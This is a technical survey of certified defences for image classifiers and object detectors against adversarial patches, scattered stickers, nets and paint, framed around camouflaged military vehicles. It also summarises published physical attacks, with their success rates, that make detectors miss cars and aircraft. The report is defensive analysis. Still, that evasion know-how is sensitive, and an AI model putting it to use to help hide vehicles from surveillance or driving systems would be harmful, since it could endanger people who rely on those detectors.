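1. A BagNet network computes a grid of features, each of which depends on a square of 33 × 33 pixels. A 416 × 416 image gives 48 × 48 features. Each feature has a score for every class.
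2. The defence sets all negative scores to zero. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the scores in every window of 8 × 8 features and credits the total to each cell in the window.
4. Each cell keeps its highest score for any class other than background. If the score is above a threshold, the cell counts as part of an object. The result is an objectness map, which shows where objects are but not what they are.
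5. Each box from the ordinary detector erases the marked cells underneath it. If the remaining cells include a dense cluster, no box accounts for them, and DetectorGuard raises an alert.

If a patch makes the detector miss a car completely, no box covers the car, so its cells stay on the map and trigger the alert. To avoid the alert, the attacker has to let the detector report a box that covers at least part of the car, which meets the guarantee at T = 0. The guarantee doesn't extend to the object's class because the map contains no labels.

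When the map misses an object that the detector finds, DetectorGuard keeps the detector's box, so it can use a fairly weak classifier without the loss of clean accuracy seen in voting classifiers. With the YOLOv4 detector on VOC, average precision fell only from 92.9% to 92.4%. A weak classifier does reduce certified recall. A lower threshold for marking cells would raise certified recall, but also the number of false alarms.

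### Why clipping tolerates several patches

Without clipping, an attacker could give one feature a car score of −1,000 and cancel the evidence from the rest of the car. Clipping limits the attacker to removing the evidence that this feature itself provided. The certification procedure therefore sets every feature that a patch could alter to zero, adds up the others, and checks whether the car's box still contains a dense cluster.

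The altered features don't have to be next to each other. For K patches, the procedure sets features to zero in K places, and the rest of the proof stays the same. The deployed defence doesn't change and still computes the map once per image, which took about 50 milliseconds in the published tests. The defender doesn't need to choose K in advance.

Xiang and Mittal also tried limiting the attacker's influence with the masking step from an earlier defence, PatchGuard, which discards a single window of suspicious features. They note that masking has only limited robustness to several patches. It also did worse than clipping against one patch, with a certified recall of 4.7% for over placements on VOC, compared with 8.3%.

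Clipping also avoids the factor of two in the voting formula. The factor arises because the rival label gains the votes that the correct label loses. In the objectness map, a cell's score only has to stay above a fixed threshold, so the attacker gains nothing by raising the background score. The same difference appears in masking, where a classifier needs combinations of 2K masks but a defence against hiding needs only K.

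### Results against two patches

The certified recalls given earlier for two 32 × 32 patches (27.3% far, 18.0% close and 3.1% over) assume a perfect detector, which Xiang and Mittal simulated from the annotations. It finds every object in a clean image, and the proof assumes that a patch can always defeat it. This isolates the performance of the objectness map, but certified recall is slightly lower with real detectors. In the larger single-patch test, replacing the perfect detector with YOLOv4 lowered it from 28.6% to 24.6% for far placements and from 8.3% to 7.5% for over placements.

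The far figure is the same for one patch and two because far patches leave the object's part of the map exactly as it was on the clean image. A far patch is at least eight cells from the object, and the windows are eight cells wide, so no window that contains part of the object can also contain an altered feature. The 27.3% should therefore hold for any number of far patches of any size, and checking only some of the pairs of positions can't have inflated it.

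Patches over the object can do much more damage. A single 32 × 32 patch alters up to 8 × 8 features, enough to fill a whole window. ObjectSeeker's 5.1% for two patches over the object, each covering 0.5% of the image, is similar to DetectorGuard's 3.1%. However, ObjectSeeker's figure is for a recovery guarantee with a real detector, while DetectorGuard's is for an alert-only guarantee with a perfect one. The samples are too small to rank the methods more finely.

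The baseline is even lower for vehicles. On KITTI's driving images, DetectorGuard certified only 2.1% of objects against a single patch placed over the object, even with the perfect detector.

### Six panels and the size of the image

Nobody has tested DetectorGuard against six patches, but geometry gives an estimate of how much evidence they could leave. For the 33 × 33 squares that lie entirely on the example vehicle, the table gives the share with no altered pixels. These shares were calculated for this report and count every possible position of the square, although the network uses only every eighth. In the right-hand column, the image is padded to a square and reduced to 416 pixels, as Xiang and Mittal did with VOC.

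| Layout | Original size, 1,000 pixels wide | Reduced to 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77% | 35% |
| B | 31% | None |

At the original size, layout A leaves most of the evidence intact because its panels sit at the edges of the box. The network can use all the clean squares between them at once, whereas a half-image mask can keep only a single clean rectangle. Layout B leaves less evidence intact because each of its panels spoils squares on every side.

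Reducing the image shrinks the vehicle and the panels, but the network's squares stay 33 pixels wide, so each square covers more of the vehicle and is more likely to include part of a panel. In layout B, every square on the vehicle then includes part of one. A defender who expects scattered panels should therefore run the objectness map at full resolution, which takes more computation but no extra views or mask combinations. The clean squares would still have to provide enough evidence to mark a dense cluster of cells, and the low results for one and two patches suggest that they often would not.

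## Guarantees that count altered pixels wherever they lie

Masks and votes both weaken as the number of elements grows. A pixel budget limits only the total number of altered pixels, regardless of how many elements there are. For the six panels, that total is 5,400. Several methods can prove such guarantees, but the published budgets range from a few pixels to a few dozen.

### Voting over random pixels

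In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) give a classifier only k of an image's d pixels, chosen at random, and replace the rest with a null value. The classifier labels many such views, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

Suppose the attacker alters ρ pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k pixels out of d, and C(d − ρ, k) of them avoid every altered pixel. Those views are the same before and after the attack, so their labels can't change. The attacker can therefore shift any label's share of the votes by at most

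Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

If the correct label has a vote share above 0.5 + Δ on the clean image, it keeps more than half of the votes under every attack on ρ pixels.

Column voting counts every view, but a 28 × 28 image has more than 10⁷⁰ possible views of 45 pixels, far too many to count. Levine and Feizi therefore pick the label from 1,000 random views and estimate its share of the votes from another 10,000, so the certificate holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

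The choice of k is a compromise. On MNIST, views of 5 pixels gave only 32% accuracy. Views of 100 pixels gave 98.8% but often include an altered pixel. Intermediate values of k gave the best certificates. In the table, the certified budget is the largest ρ for which the method certifies at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Pixels in the image | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Certified budget |
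|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 |

The ImageNet figure is low partly because the classifier mislabels many clean images. Among the images it labels correctly, the median is 33 pixels. A better classifier could hardly raise that median, because with k = 1,000, Δ passes one half at 35 pixels, so even a unanimous vote can't certify more than 34.

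On MNIST, the best attack that Levine and Feizi tried had to alter 31 pixels in the median image to succeed, so the true limit for that classifier lies between 8 and 31.

### Later methods

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) compared several later methods on MNIST. Jia and colleagues raised the certified budget from 8 pixels to 10 with a tighter analysis of the same vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd split the pixels into fixed groups that don't overlap, and each group casts one vote. An altered pixel can then change only one vote, and the defender can count the votes exactly. This method certified 9 pixels with a simple majority and 12 with a more elaborate way of combining the votes.

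Pal and colleagues' classifier, Box-NN, reached 13 without voting. It stores labelled templates, each of which gives an allowed range of values for every pixel. The "box" in its name refers to these ranges, not to a detector's bounding boxes. The distance from an image to a template is the number of pixels outside their allowed range, and the image gets the label of the nearest template.

Let d₁ be the distance to the nearest template and d₂ the distance to the nearest template with a different label. Altering one pixel changes each distance by at most one, so the label stays the same as long as the attacker alters fewer than (d₂ − d₁)/2 pixels.

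On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, Box-NN certified 22 pixels, compared with 16 for randomized ablation. But Pal and colleagues concede that the templates are hard to learn on more complicated datasets, so Box-NN is not yet an option for photographs of vehicles.

In a preliminary experiment, Chiang and colleagues also adapted their patch certificate to altered pixels that can lie anywhere in the image. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values. Each value can change by at most 1, so altering ρ pixels can change the sum by at most the total of the ρ largest absolute weights. The method computes the resulting range for every first-layer neuron and carries these ranges through the later layers.

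On MNIST, it reached a certified accuracy of 90.8% against four pixels and 86.8% against ten, compared with 79.1% and 29.2% for randomized ablation. On CIFAR-10 it did worse than randomized ablation, with 31.2% against four pixels compared with 61.3%. Chiang and colleagues also list 45.0% for randomized ablation against ten pixels on CIFAR-10. This looks like an error, because the clean accuracy they give matches the model with k = 75, for which Δ is already above one half at ten pixels.

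This bound is loose because it uses a different worst-case set of ρ pixels for each neuron, which allows for more damage than any single attack could do. It is loosest for convolutional networks, where each neuron in the first layer takes input from only a small square of the image. With a 3 × 3 filter, nine altered pixels are enough to control a neuron completely, and the bound then treats every neuron in that layer as controlled at once. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the filters to 11 × 11 to reduce this effect, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 13.8% with a convolutional network, compared with 25.6% with a fully connected one.

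### Six panels as a pixel budget

Suppose again that the image is a 45,000-pixel crop of the example vehicle. The panels alter 5,400 of those pixels, or 12%. The table applies the randomized ablation formula to this case. Its figures are calculations, not published results.

| Pixels kept | Views with no altered pixel | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 82% |
| 5 | 53% | 97% |
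| 6 | 46% | Impossible |

The classifier can receive at most five pixels of the vehicle, and it must label 97% of these views correctly. Five pixels were not enough to recognise even a handwritten digit reliably, so this method cannot provide a certificate for six panels.

Changing the resolution doesn't help, because Δ depends almost entirely on the share of pixels altered, which stays at about 12%. Using the whole image doesn't help either. The panels cover only 0.9% of it, so the classifier can use up to 76 pixels, but on average only about six of them fall on the vehicle.

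The later methods run into the same difficulty:

- With separate groups of pixels, 5,400 altered pixels can change 5,400 votes, so the correct label needs a lead of more than 10,800. The crop has enough pixels for that many groups only if the groups average about four pixels each.
- With Box-NN, the nearest template with a wrong label would have to be more than 10,800 pixels further away than the nearest correct one, which is 24% of the crop.
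- With the bound of Chiang and colleagues, 5,400 free pixels would control every neuron whose filter is 73 × 73 pixels or smaller.

### The price of covering every pattern

All of these proofs give the same result for six solid panels as for 5,400 separate dots, although dots can affect far more of the vehicle. Just 36 single pixels, spaced 33 apart in four rows of nine, would touch every 33 × 33 square on the vehicle, whereas the panels of layout A leave 77% of those squares clean. A defender who has to allow for pixels placed anywhere therefore can't count on any of the large clean areas that masks, blocks and DetectorGuard need.

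Nobody is likely to build such an attack on a real vehicle. Paint, stickers and netting alter connected areas of the image, and each dot would have to fill exactly one camera pixel and stay aligned with it as the vehicle and camera move.

Results on CIFAR-10 give a rough idea of how much harder certification is when the altered pixels can lie anywhere. Column voting certified 57.6% of the images against a 5 × 5 patch, which alters 25 pixels, while randomized ablation certified half of the images against only 7 pixels in any position. The difference can be small when very few pixels are altered and the images are simple. On MNIST, Chiang and colleagues certified 91.5% of the images against a 2 × 2 patch and 90.8% against any four pixels.

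### Covering designs

The methods described so far build a special classifier designed to provide the guarantee. Exact verification instead takes an ordinary network and a particular image, and determines whether any change to ρ pixels can alter the label. Trying every set of pixels is infeasible, since a 28 × 28 image has 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels.

A covering design reduces this number. It is a family of larger pixel sets, chosen so that every set of ρ pixels lies inside at least one of them. If the label can't change when all the pixels in a larger set take arbitrary values, it can't change when the attacker alters only some of them. Proving this for every set in the family therefore guarantees that the label can't change when the attacker alters at most ρ pixels, wherever they lie.

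Call the seven pixels of a tiny image A to G. For a budget of two, these seven sets of three pixels are enough:

ABD, BCE, CDF, DEG, AEF, BFG, ACG

Each of the 21 possible pairs lies in one of them. A covering mask set uses the same idea, but each mask blanks out its pixels and needs only one run of the network. Here the pixels can still vary, so a verifier has to bound the network's output for every value they could take.

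Calzone, published in 2023, was the first verifier to work this way. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, describe its procedure:

1. Calzone tests random pixel sets of each size up to 99, to estimate how often a fast verifier succeeds and how long it takes.
2. From these estimates, it chooses the set sizes that should give the shortest total time, and takes a covering design from a database.
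3. The fast verifier checks each set. It replaces the network's curved functions with linear bounds, so it can fail on a set that is actually safe.
4. If the check fails, Calzone splits the set into smaller ones with another covering design. Once a failing set contains only ρ pixels, a slow exact solver either proves it safe or finds a successful attack.

Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when the budget was five pixels, partly because its covering designs for that size contained on average 8.4 times as many sets as the best known theoretical minimum.

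Shapira and colleagues built a successor, CoVerD, which starts from much smaller designs taken from projective geometry. These designs exist only for certain image sizes, so CoVerD takes one for a larger image and deletes the surplus pixels. The remaining sets differ in size but still cover every choice of ρ pixels.

In one MNIST example with a budget of four pixels, CoVerD used 292,561 sets of about 34 pixels instead of 137,561 sets of about 41, because the fast verifier succeeded on 94% of sets with 34 pixels and only 66% of those with 41. The proof took 659,326 checks and 23.5 minutes on eight A100 graphics cards. Checking every group of four pixels would have required 1.6 × 10¹⁰ checks. On average, CoVerD proved images safe 2.8 times faster than Calzone for four pixels and 5.1 times faster for five. It also completed some proofs for six pixels within 42 minutes.

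### FocusBranch

Calzone and CoVerD need sets that contain all the altered pixels. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. A single check can cover every attack that alters at least a given number of pixels inside a set, wherever the other altered pixels lie. With a budget of five altered pixels, for example, one check can cover all attacks that include pixel 17. If the check fails, FocusBranch either splits the set or fixes the position of one more altered pixel. When all five positions are fixed, it uses the exact solver.

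The table totals the results for the eleven networks that Deng and colleagues tested at all four budgets. Each network has between 384 and 4,504 neurons and classified 100 images of 28 × 28 pixels. Before trying to prove anything, the researchers ran an attack and set aside every image on which it succeeded. The last column gives the results of a 2026 version of CoVerD with tighter bounds.

| Altered pixels | Correctly classified images with a known attack | Images left to prove | Proven by FocusBranch | Proven by improved CoVerD |
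|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 940 | 940 | 940 |
| 4 | 20% | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 30% | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 39% | 646 | 367 | 131 |

The time limit was 30 minutes per image on a server with four H100 graphics cards. For five altered pixels, successful proofs took 75 seconds on average for fully connected networks and 151 seconds for convolutional ones.

FocusBranch is clearly an improvement, but the second column matters more for camouflage. With six altered pixels, less than 1% of the image, an attack exists for 39% of the images that these networks classify correctly, so no verifier can certify those images at that budget. Guarantees for larger budgets would require more robust networks.

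Larger networks are also much harder to verify. The largest in the study had 34,688 neurons, and Deng and colleagues tested it only with three altered pixels. They proved 8 of 9 images robust, in about 13 minutes each. On a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons, they proved 4 of 5 images robust to three altered pixels.

### From small classifiers to detectors

These papers certify only image classifiers, not object detectors. The first obstacle to exact verification of a detector is its size. A single convolutional layer with 16 filters, applied at half resolution to the example image of 1,000 × 600 pixels, has 2.4 million neurons. That is about 70 times as many as the largest network in the FocusBranch tests, and a detector has many such layers.

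A detector also has more outputs to check than a classifier, for which the verifier has to show that one score stays above the others. For a detector, the verifier has to show that at least one correctly labeled box still overlaps the vehicle, and that the later step that removes duplicate boxes doesn't discard it.

Covering designs would fail at a budget of 5,400 pixels, even with a small network. Each set would have to contain at least that many pixels, or 12% of the vehicle crop. Calzone stopped at sets of 99 out of 784 pixels, about 13%, because most networks were no longer safe when larger sets took arbitrary values. Even if each set could contain half of the crop, a counting argument shows that a covering design would need more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ sets.

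### Counting small squares instead of pixels

Limiting how many small squares of the image the attacker can alter is a compromise between allowing a few patches and allowing changes to pixels anywhere. The papers above don't test this limit, and the figures below are calculations.

If the vehicle crop is divided into 200 cells of 15 × 15 pixels, a 30 × 30 pixel panel touches at most nine cells wherever it lies, so six panels touch at most 54. A certificate for any 54 cells therefore covers six panels anywhere on the vehicle. It also covers thirteen scraps of netting, each up to 16 × 16 pixels, because each scrap touches at most four cells. The defender does not have to choose K or the shapes.

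Randomized ablation works with cells in the same way as with pixels. The formula now has d = 200 and ρ = 54:

| What the classifier sees | Pixels visible | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate pixels | 5 | 97% |
| One cell | 225 | 77% |
| Two cells | 450 | 97% |

For the same share of the votes, the classifier receives 450 pixels in two connected squares instead of five isolated dots. With only 19,900 pairs of cells, the defender can count every view and get an exact guarantee. The views are still small, at two cells, or 1% of the crop. The panels also touch 27% of the cells while covering only 12% of the area, because partly covered cells count as whole cells.

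Connected elements help exact verification even more. If the verifier only has to allow for 30 × 30 panels, each panel fits inside one of 144 squares of 45 × 45 pixels. Two panels then require 10,440 sets, far fewer than the checks in the CoVerD example. Six panels require about 14 billion sets, which is far fewer than the 10¹⁶⁰⁰ for free pixels but still too slow to check. At the speed of the CoVerD example, eight graphics cards would need almost a year per image.

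The proofs would be the harder part. Six of these squares can cover 27% of the crop, whereas two cover at most 9%. The verifier would have to prove that the label stays the same whatever all six contain. In the MNIST example, the fast verifier failed on a third of the pixel sets that covered 5% of the image. The pixels in those sets were scattered, however, and a network may tolerate changes to two squares better than changes spread over the whole object.

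## Deciding whether a camouflaged target falls under any guarantee

None of the methods so far gives a usable proof for six panels placed anywhere on a vehicle. This matters because, in published tests, scattered stickers, nets and patterns often make detectors perform much worse.

### Several patches on one target

*You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes an early attack by Eykholt and colleagues in which two separate stickers on a stop sign made a detector take it for another object. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached flat screens to several places on a real car, because a camera moving around a car soon loses sight of any single screen. They changed the pictures on the screens to suit the camera's position. In the most successful test, the YOLOv2 detector missed the car in 90% of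 the video frames. Pictures made for one car misled the detector up to 71% of the time on other car models.

More recent work shows that plain colours can be enough to make detectors miss aircraft. In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed four single-coloured squares on each of 407 aircraft in 100 aerial images. A search program chose the positions and colours using only the detector's output. The table gives each detector's average precision and the share of aircraft it missed. The attack results come from the more successful of two versions of the search.

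| Detector | Missed, clean images | Missed, random noise | Missed, four squares | Average precision, clean | Average precision, four squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3u | 4.7% | 7.1% | 78.9% | 95.3% | 18.9% |
| YOLOv5u | 1.5% | 3.0% | 79.6% | 98.2% | 14.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.9% | 11.3% | 95.1% | 96.0% | 1.7% |

Random noise does little, so most of the damage comes from the choice of colours and positions. Not every miss in this table would break a certificate, because Guo and colleagues count an aircraft as missed if no box with the right label reaches an IoU of 0.3. A small box around the tail would count as a miss but satisfy a certificate at T = 0. They also stuck coloured paper on four metal model aircraft, and YOLOv5u missed all four, though only from one fixed camera position.

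Elements placed beside the target can also work. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked a YOLOv3 detector that finds cars from above. They compared one patch on the car's roof with two or three long strips on the ground around the car. On clean images, the detector's mean average precision (mAP, average precision averaged over classes) was 56.2%.

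| Placement | mAP, random pattern | mAP, optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|
| One patch on the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% |
| Three strips around the car | 27.3% | 7.5% |
| Two strips beside the car | 39.7% | 10.9% |

These results come from patterns inserted into images by computer. Woo and Lee then printed the roof patch and the three strips and filmed real cars from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The roof patch, a sheet of about one square metre, reduced the detector's confidence to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. It would cover roughly an eighth of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The strips, which had lowered confidence the most in the digital test, did worse outdoors because they appeared less consistently on camera.

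Printed attacks can also have almost no effect. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) compared optimised roof decals with control decals of the same size. On four detectors, the optimised pattern raised the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over the control. A test with real prints found no effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted in simulation. It showed only that the true rate was no higher than 13.3%.

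### Patterns and nets over the whole target

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with the first physical camouflage pattern for vehicles and notes the military importance of such attacks. Researchers usually test these patterns in a simulator and then on small models. For example, *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) photographs a virtual car from 1,440 directions, at eight elevations and every two degrees around it, and then prints the pattern on 1:24 scale models.

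Two more papers report success in both digital and physical tests. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) claims a stronger effect than earlier patterns. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that its patterns also work on detectors not used to design them, but that the method does not model the vehicle's three-dimensional shape or changes of viewpoint.

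The effect doesn't require bright colours. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) dressed computer-generated people in angular patterns in fixed palettes such as woodland, desert and night. The detector's average precision was between 0.59 and 0.70 with random patterns in these colours, but between 0.26 and 0.29 with optimised ones. Nobody has yet tried these patterns on real cloth.

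Camouflage that wasn't designed to fool a detector can also lower its accuracy. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 15 types of vehicle without camouflage and collected 303 photographs of military vehicles under real camouflage. The detector's mAP fell from 86.6% on bare vehicles to 56.8% on camouflaged ones. It was 54.1% under foliage, 60.4% under netting and 75.4% under multi-spectral covers, which are designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

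Most of this drop seems to come from confusing similar vehicle types, which Stein and colleagues identify as the difficulty in this test. They explain that the photographs are mostly close-ups in which the vehicles remain clearly visible. A detector that reports a Leopard 2 tank as an M1A2 makes an error on this test, but a driver or sentry would still know that a tank is there. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often camouflage hides a vehicle completely.

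### The decision procedure

An operator who expects such elements can use the following procedure to work out whether any certificate applies. No paper sets it out, but each step uses a published method or a calculation based on one.

1. List the elements. For each one, write down its largest size in pixels and whether the attacker can move it. Include elements on the ground beside the target.
2. Measure the enclosing rectangle and the largest clean rectangle, both as shares of the target's box.
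3. Choose a description. If the enclosing rectangle leaves most of the target free, treat the elements as one patch. If they form two or three clusters, use one patch for each cluster. If they are spread out but leave a large clean rectangle, use half-image masks. Otherwise, only small masks, block votes or a budget of pixels or cells remain.
4. Compute the number of masked images, the lead that the vote needs, or the size of the budget. Reject the description if the masks hide the target or the required lead exceeds the number of votes.
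5. Look up the certified recall for over placement in a test whose threat model contains the chosen one, on images similar to the operator's own. For elements that stay off the target, use the close or far figure.
6. Check that the test covered every placement and not just a sample.

The second step needs both rectangles because they can lead to opposite conclusions. The rectangle around Woo and Lee's three strips encloses the whole car, so a single-patch certificate is useless. But none of the car's pixels are altered, and three half-image masks, one for each strip, can cover all the strips and leave nearly the entire car visible.

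To find out whether a guarantee covers a particular vehicle, the operator has to photograph it without the camouflage elements, draw its true bounding box and run the certification procedure on those photographs. The result holds only for those scenes, so a change in light or camera angle requires another check.

### Three targets

The table shows the first two steps and the search for a published test, applied to the example vehicle. The vehicle's box is 300 × 150 pixels in a 1,000 × 600 image. The four stickers are 12 × 12 pixels each and sit within a 40 × 40 pixel square on a door. The net is a regular mesh with strands 5 pixels wide and 20 × 20 pixel gaps. All of these figures are calculations.

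| Target | Share of box altered | Enclosing rectangle | Largest clean rectangle | Published test that covers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four clustered stickers | 1.3% | 3.6% | At least 43% | One 1% square |
| Six panels, layout A | 12% | 100% | 60% | None |
| Six panels, layout B | 12% | 42% | 20% | One 10% square |
| Net | 36% | 100% | 0.9% | None |
| Paint over everything | 100% | 100% | None | None |

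The stickers pass every step. The square enclosing them is smaller than the 77 × 77 square in the standard test, so the ObjectSeeker results for one patch apply wherever the cluster lies. The defence takes about 2.3 seconds per image on the graphics card used in the published timings. With the YOLOR detector, it certified 10.3% of objects in driving images and 18.0% in VOC, in a test that covered all placements. The figures for these stickers can't be lower on the same images and may be higher, because the cluster is only about half as wide as the test patch.

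If the attacker moves one sticker to the other end of the vehicle, the rectangle enclosing all the stickers may cover most of the bounding box. The operator then has to treat the stickers as two patches. Both patches fit inside the squares used in the two-patch test, in which ObjectSeeker certified 5.1% of objects. But that test covered only a sample of placements, so the target fails the last step.

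Whether any guarantee covers the six panels depends on their layout and on whether the attacker can change it. A 10% square measures about 245 × 245 pixels here and contains layout B. Xiang and colleagues tested squares of that size, but certified recall was below the 18.0% for a 1% square. A 10% square in the middle of this vehicle would also leave only a narrow strip uncovered at each end.

Layout A is more promising, although no published test covers it. If the panels stay in the two rows along the top and bottom edges, the defender needs only views that show a horizontal band of the image. Thirty horizontal lines give 435 such bands, which take about 8 seconds to process. One of them always shows 40% to 53% of the vehicle and no panels. An operator could run this check today, and it would also cover extra panels in the same two rows.

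Camouflage panels that can go anywhere on the vehicle do not fall under a guarantee, however they are described. Half-image masks may leave too little of the vehicle visible in one piece, voting over columns is impossible when four panels are in separate columns, and voting over random pixels can use only five pixels at a time. Voting over blocks is still possible in theory, but no published test covers it.

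None of these methods gives a guarantee for the vehicle under the net, even though 64% of it remains visible and a person could probably recognise it easily. The largest clean rectangle is a single gap in the net. Fewer than 1% of the 19 × 19 blocks avoid every strand, and a vote over random pixels could use only one pixel per view.

A set of masks could work if the mesh were perfectly regular. Each mask would be a copy of the mesh with strands 9 pixels wide instead of 5. Since the pattern repeats every 25 pixels, five positions in each direction cover every shift, so 25 masks are enough. Each leaves 41% of the vehicle visible in small squares. This set would rarely fit a real net, because nets sag and the spacing changes with distance and viewing angle. The calculation still shows that the net is a problem for existing methods but not impossible to certify against.

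With paint over the whole vehicle, there is nothing left to measure.

### The empty-scene argument

A simple argument shows that a fully covered vehicle can't have a useful certificate, whatever method the defender uses. Let x be the clean image and e an image of the same scene without the vehicle. Suppose that the altered region covers everything that distinguishes the two scenes, so that x and e are identical outside it. The attacker may paint any picture there, including e itself. With r again 0 in the altered region and 1 elsewhere, the attacked image is then

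x′ = x ⊙ r + e ⊙ (1 − r) = e.

The certificate therefore has to cover the empty scene as one of the attacks. If the certificate is valid, the detector reports a vehicle in x′, even though x′ shows an empty road. A detector that correctly reports no vehicle there can't have the certificate. If the guarantee is to hold for vehicles in any position, the detector must report one wherever a vehicle of that size could stand.

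Xiang and colleagues exclude attacks in which the patch hides the whole object from the start. They call defending against them meaningless, since not even a human can detect something completely invisible. Under the empty-scene argument, a defender can also only obtain the guarantee by accepting constant false detections.

The argument also applies to partial cover. If one wheel remains clean, the attacker can produce a picture of a loose wheel beside an empty road, and a certified detector would have to report a vehicle there too. A useful certificate therefore requires the clean part of the target to be something found only on such targets. The band across the middle of layout A, with its doors, windows and wheel arches, probably meets this condition, but a few square centimetres of green metal would not.

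The argument does not rule out a certificate when there is evidence of the vehicle outside the painted region. For example, if the vehicle casts a shadow on clean ground, x and e differ there. But the detector would then have to report a vehicle for every shadow of that shape. A thermal camera or a sequence of frames could add evidence that paint does not change, although multi-spectral covers are designed to remove some of it.

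Faster computers and better networks cannot overcome the empty-scene argument, because it does not depend on either. For six free panels, the only obstacle to using small masks is running time, which a better way of grouping the masks could reduce, as it does for half-image masks. A certificate for the stickers is already practical to compute, but it covers only one object in ten in driving images because current detectors often fail to recognise what the masks leave visible. Better training could improve that.

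### Real paint has a limited range of colours

Certificates also cover colours that no printer, cloth or branch can produce, so they cover many attacks that nobody could carry out. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for detecting cars from above, makes a similar point about its attacker, who can alter only a patch on the car's roof and does not know the defence.

In principle, restricting the colours can make a proof possible. The certificate of Chiang and colleagues allows pixel values from 0 to 1. If the available inks only range from 0.2 to 0.7, the network's output can change less, so the same calculation should certify more images. A restriction could even avoid the empty-scene argument, because an attacker with no paint that matches the road can't reproduce the empty road exactly.

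But no published certificate for detectors uses this restriction on colours. ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard assume that the attacker fully controls whatever the altered pixels can influence, so they would certify exactly the same objects if the attacker had only two colours. Camouflage also deliberately uses the colours of its surroundings, so the restriction is least reliable at excluding the empty scene in the cases where the operator most needs it excluded.

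The experiments do not suggest that limited colours make attacks harmless, either. Guo and colleagues used plain squares in their aircraft attacks, and the Voronoi patterns used fixed camouflage palettes. Shrestha and colleagues measured a printer's colours by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colour patches. They optimised some decals for those colours and others for an evenly spaced set of digital colours. The printer's colours weakened the attack on two of four detectors but strengthened it on three of six models that label every pixel of an image.

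Distance gives more reason for optimism because it limits the detail an attacker can use. In the same study, a decal two metres wide is only about 36 pixels across when each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, and the camera averages away any finer detail. Again, no certificate for detectors takes this limit into account.

### The vehicle limits the layout

Camouflage can only go in some places, because panels need flat surfaces, nets need attachment points, and crews can't cover windows or sensors they use. Limits on position, unlike limits on colour, fit directly into the existing proofs, because the defender only has to remove the impossible regions from R.

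Knowing that the panels are in a fixed arrangement can greatly reduce the number of masks needed. If the six panels of layout A are bolted to the vehicle and only the vehicle's position in the image is unknown, one mask can consist of six 45 × 45 squares arranged like the panels. Moving this mask in steps of 16 pixels covers every position of the vehicle with 1,276 masks. Each leaves at least 73% of the vehicle's box visible, and the whole set takes about 24 seconds per image. If the panels could move independently, the same squares would need about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations.

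This gives a proof, but only for the layout in question. The set also covers only one distance and one viewing direction. Using a separate set for each of the 1,440 directions in the simulator test would take nearly ten hours per image, and other distances would add more time. The operator could use fewer directions if the camera always looks from above.

The guarantee no longer holds once the attacker breaks the proof's assumption, for example by hanging a panel from a mirror. An operator can rely on the guarantee for friendly vehicles with standard fittings, because the operator controls their layout. For an opponent's vehicles, the assumed limits are only guesses about what the opponent will do.

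### An alert instead of a detection

Some operators don't need the detector to find the vehicle, as long as it warns them that something is wrong. DetectorGuard can prove this weaker guarantee, but for patches over the object, it certified even fewer objects than ObjectSeeker did.

The empty-scene argument also applies to alerts. If the attacked image is identical to an image of an empty road, the system has to report a vehicle or raise an alarm on every empty road, and a constant alarm is as useless as a constant vehicle detection.

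Mistaking a loose wheel for a vehicle does less harm when the detector alerts a guard, who can walk over and look, than when it triggers a braking system. An operator who tolerates more false alarms can lower the detector's confidence threshold and certify vehicles from smaller clean fragments. How much this would help against scattered elements is an open question.

### Ordinary camouflage is not optimised against a model

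Most nets and paint schemes are meant to fool people, and their makers have never seen the detector, so a worst-case guarantee may be stricter than necessary. In tests by Guo and colleagues, random noise hid few aircraft, while optimised squares hid most. Shrestha and colleagues attribute much of the apparent success of decals against detectors to simply having any object on the roof.

Larger elements reduce detection performance even without optimisation. In Woo and Lee's tests, random patterns on a car's roof cut the mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and Stein and colleagues measured losses caused by ordinary foliage and netting.

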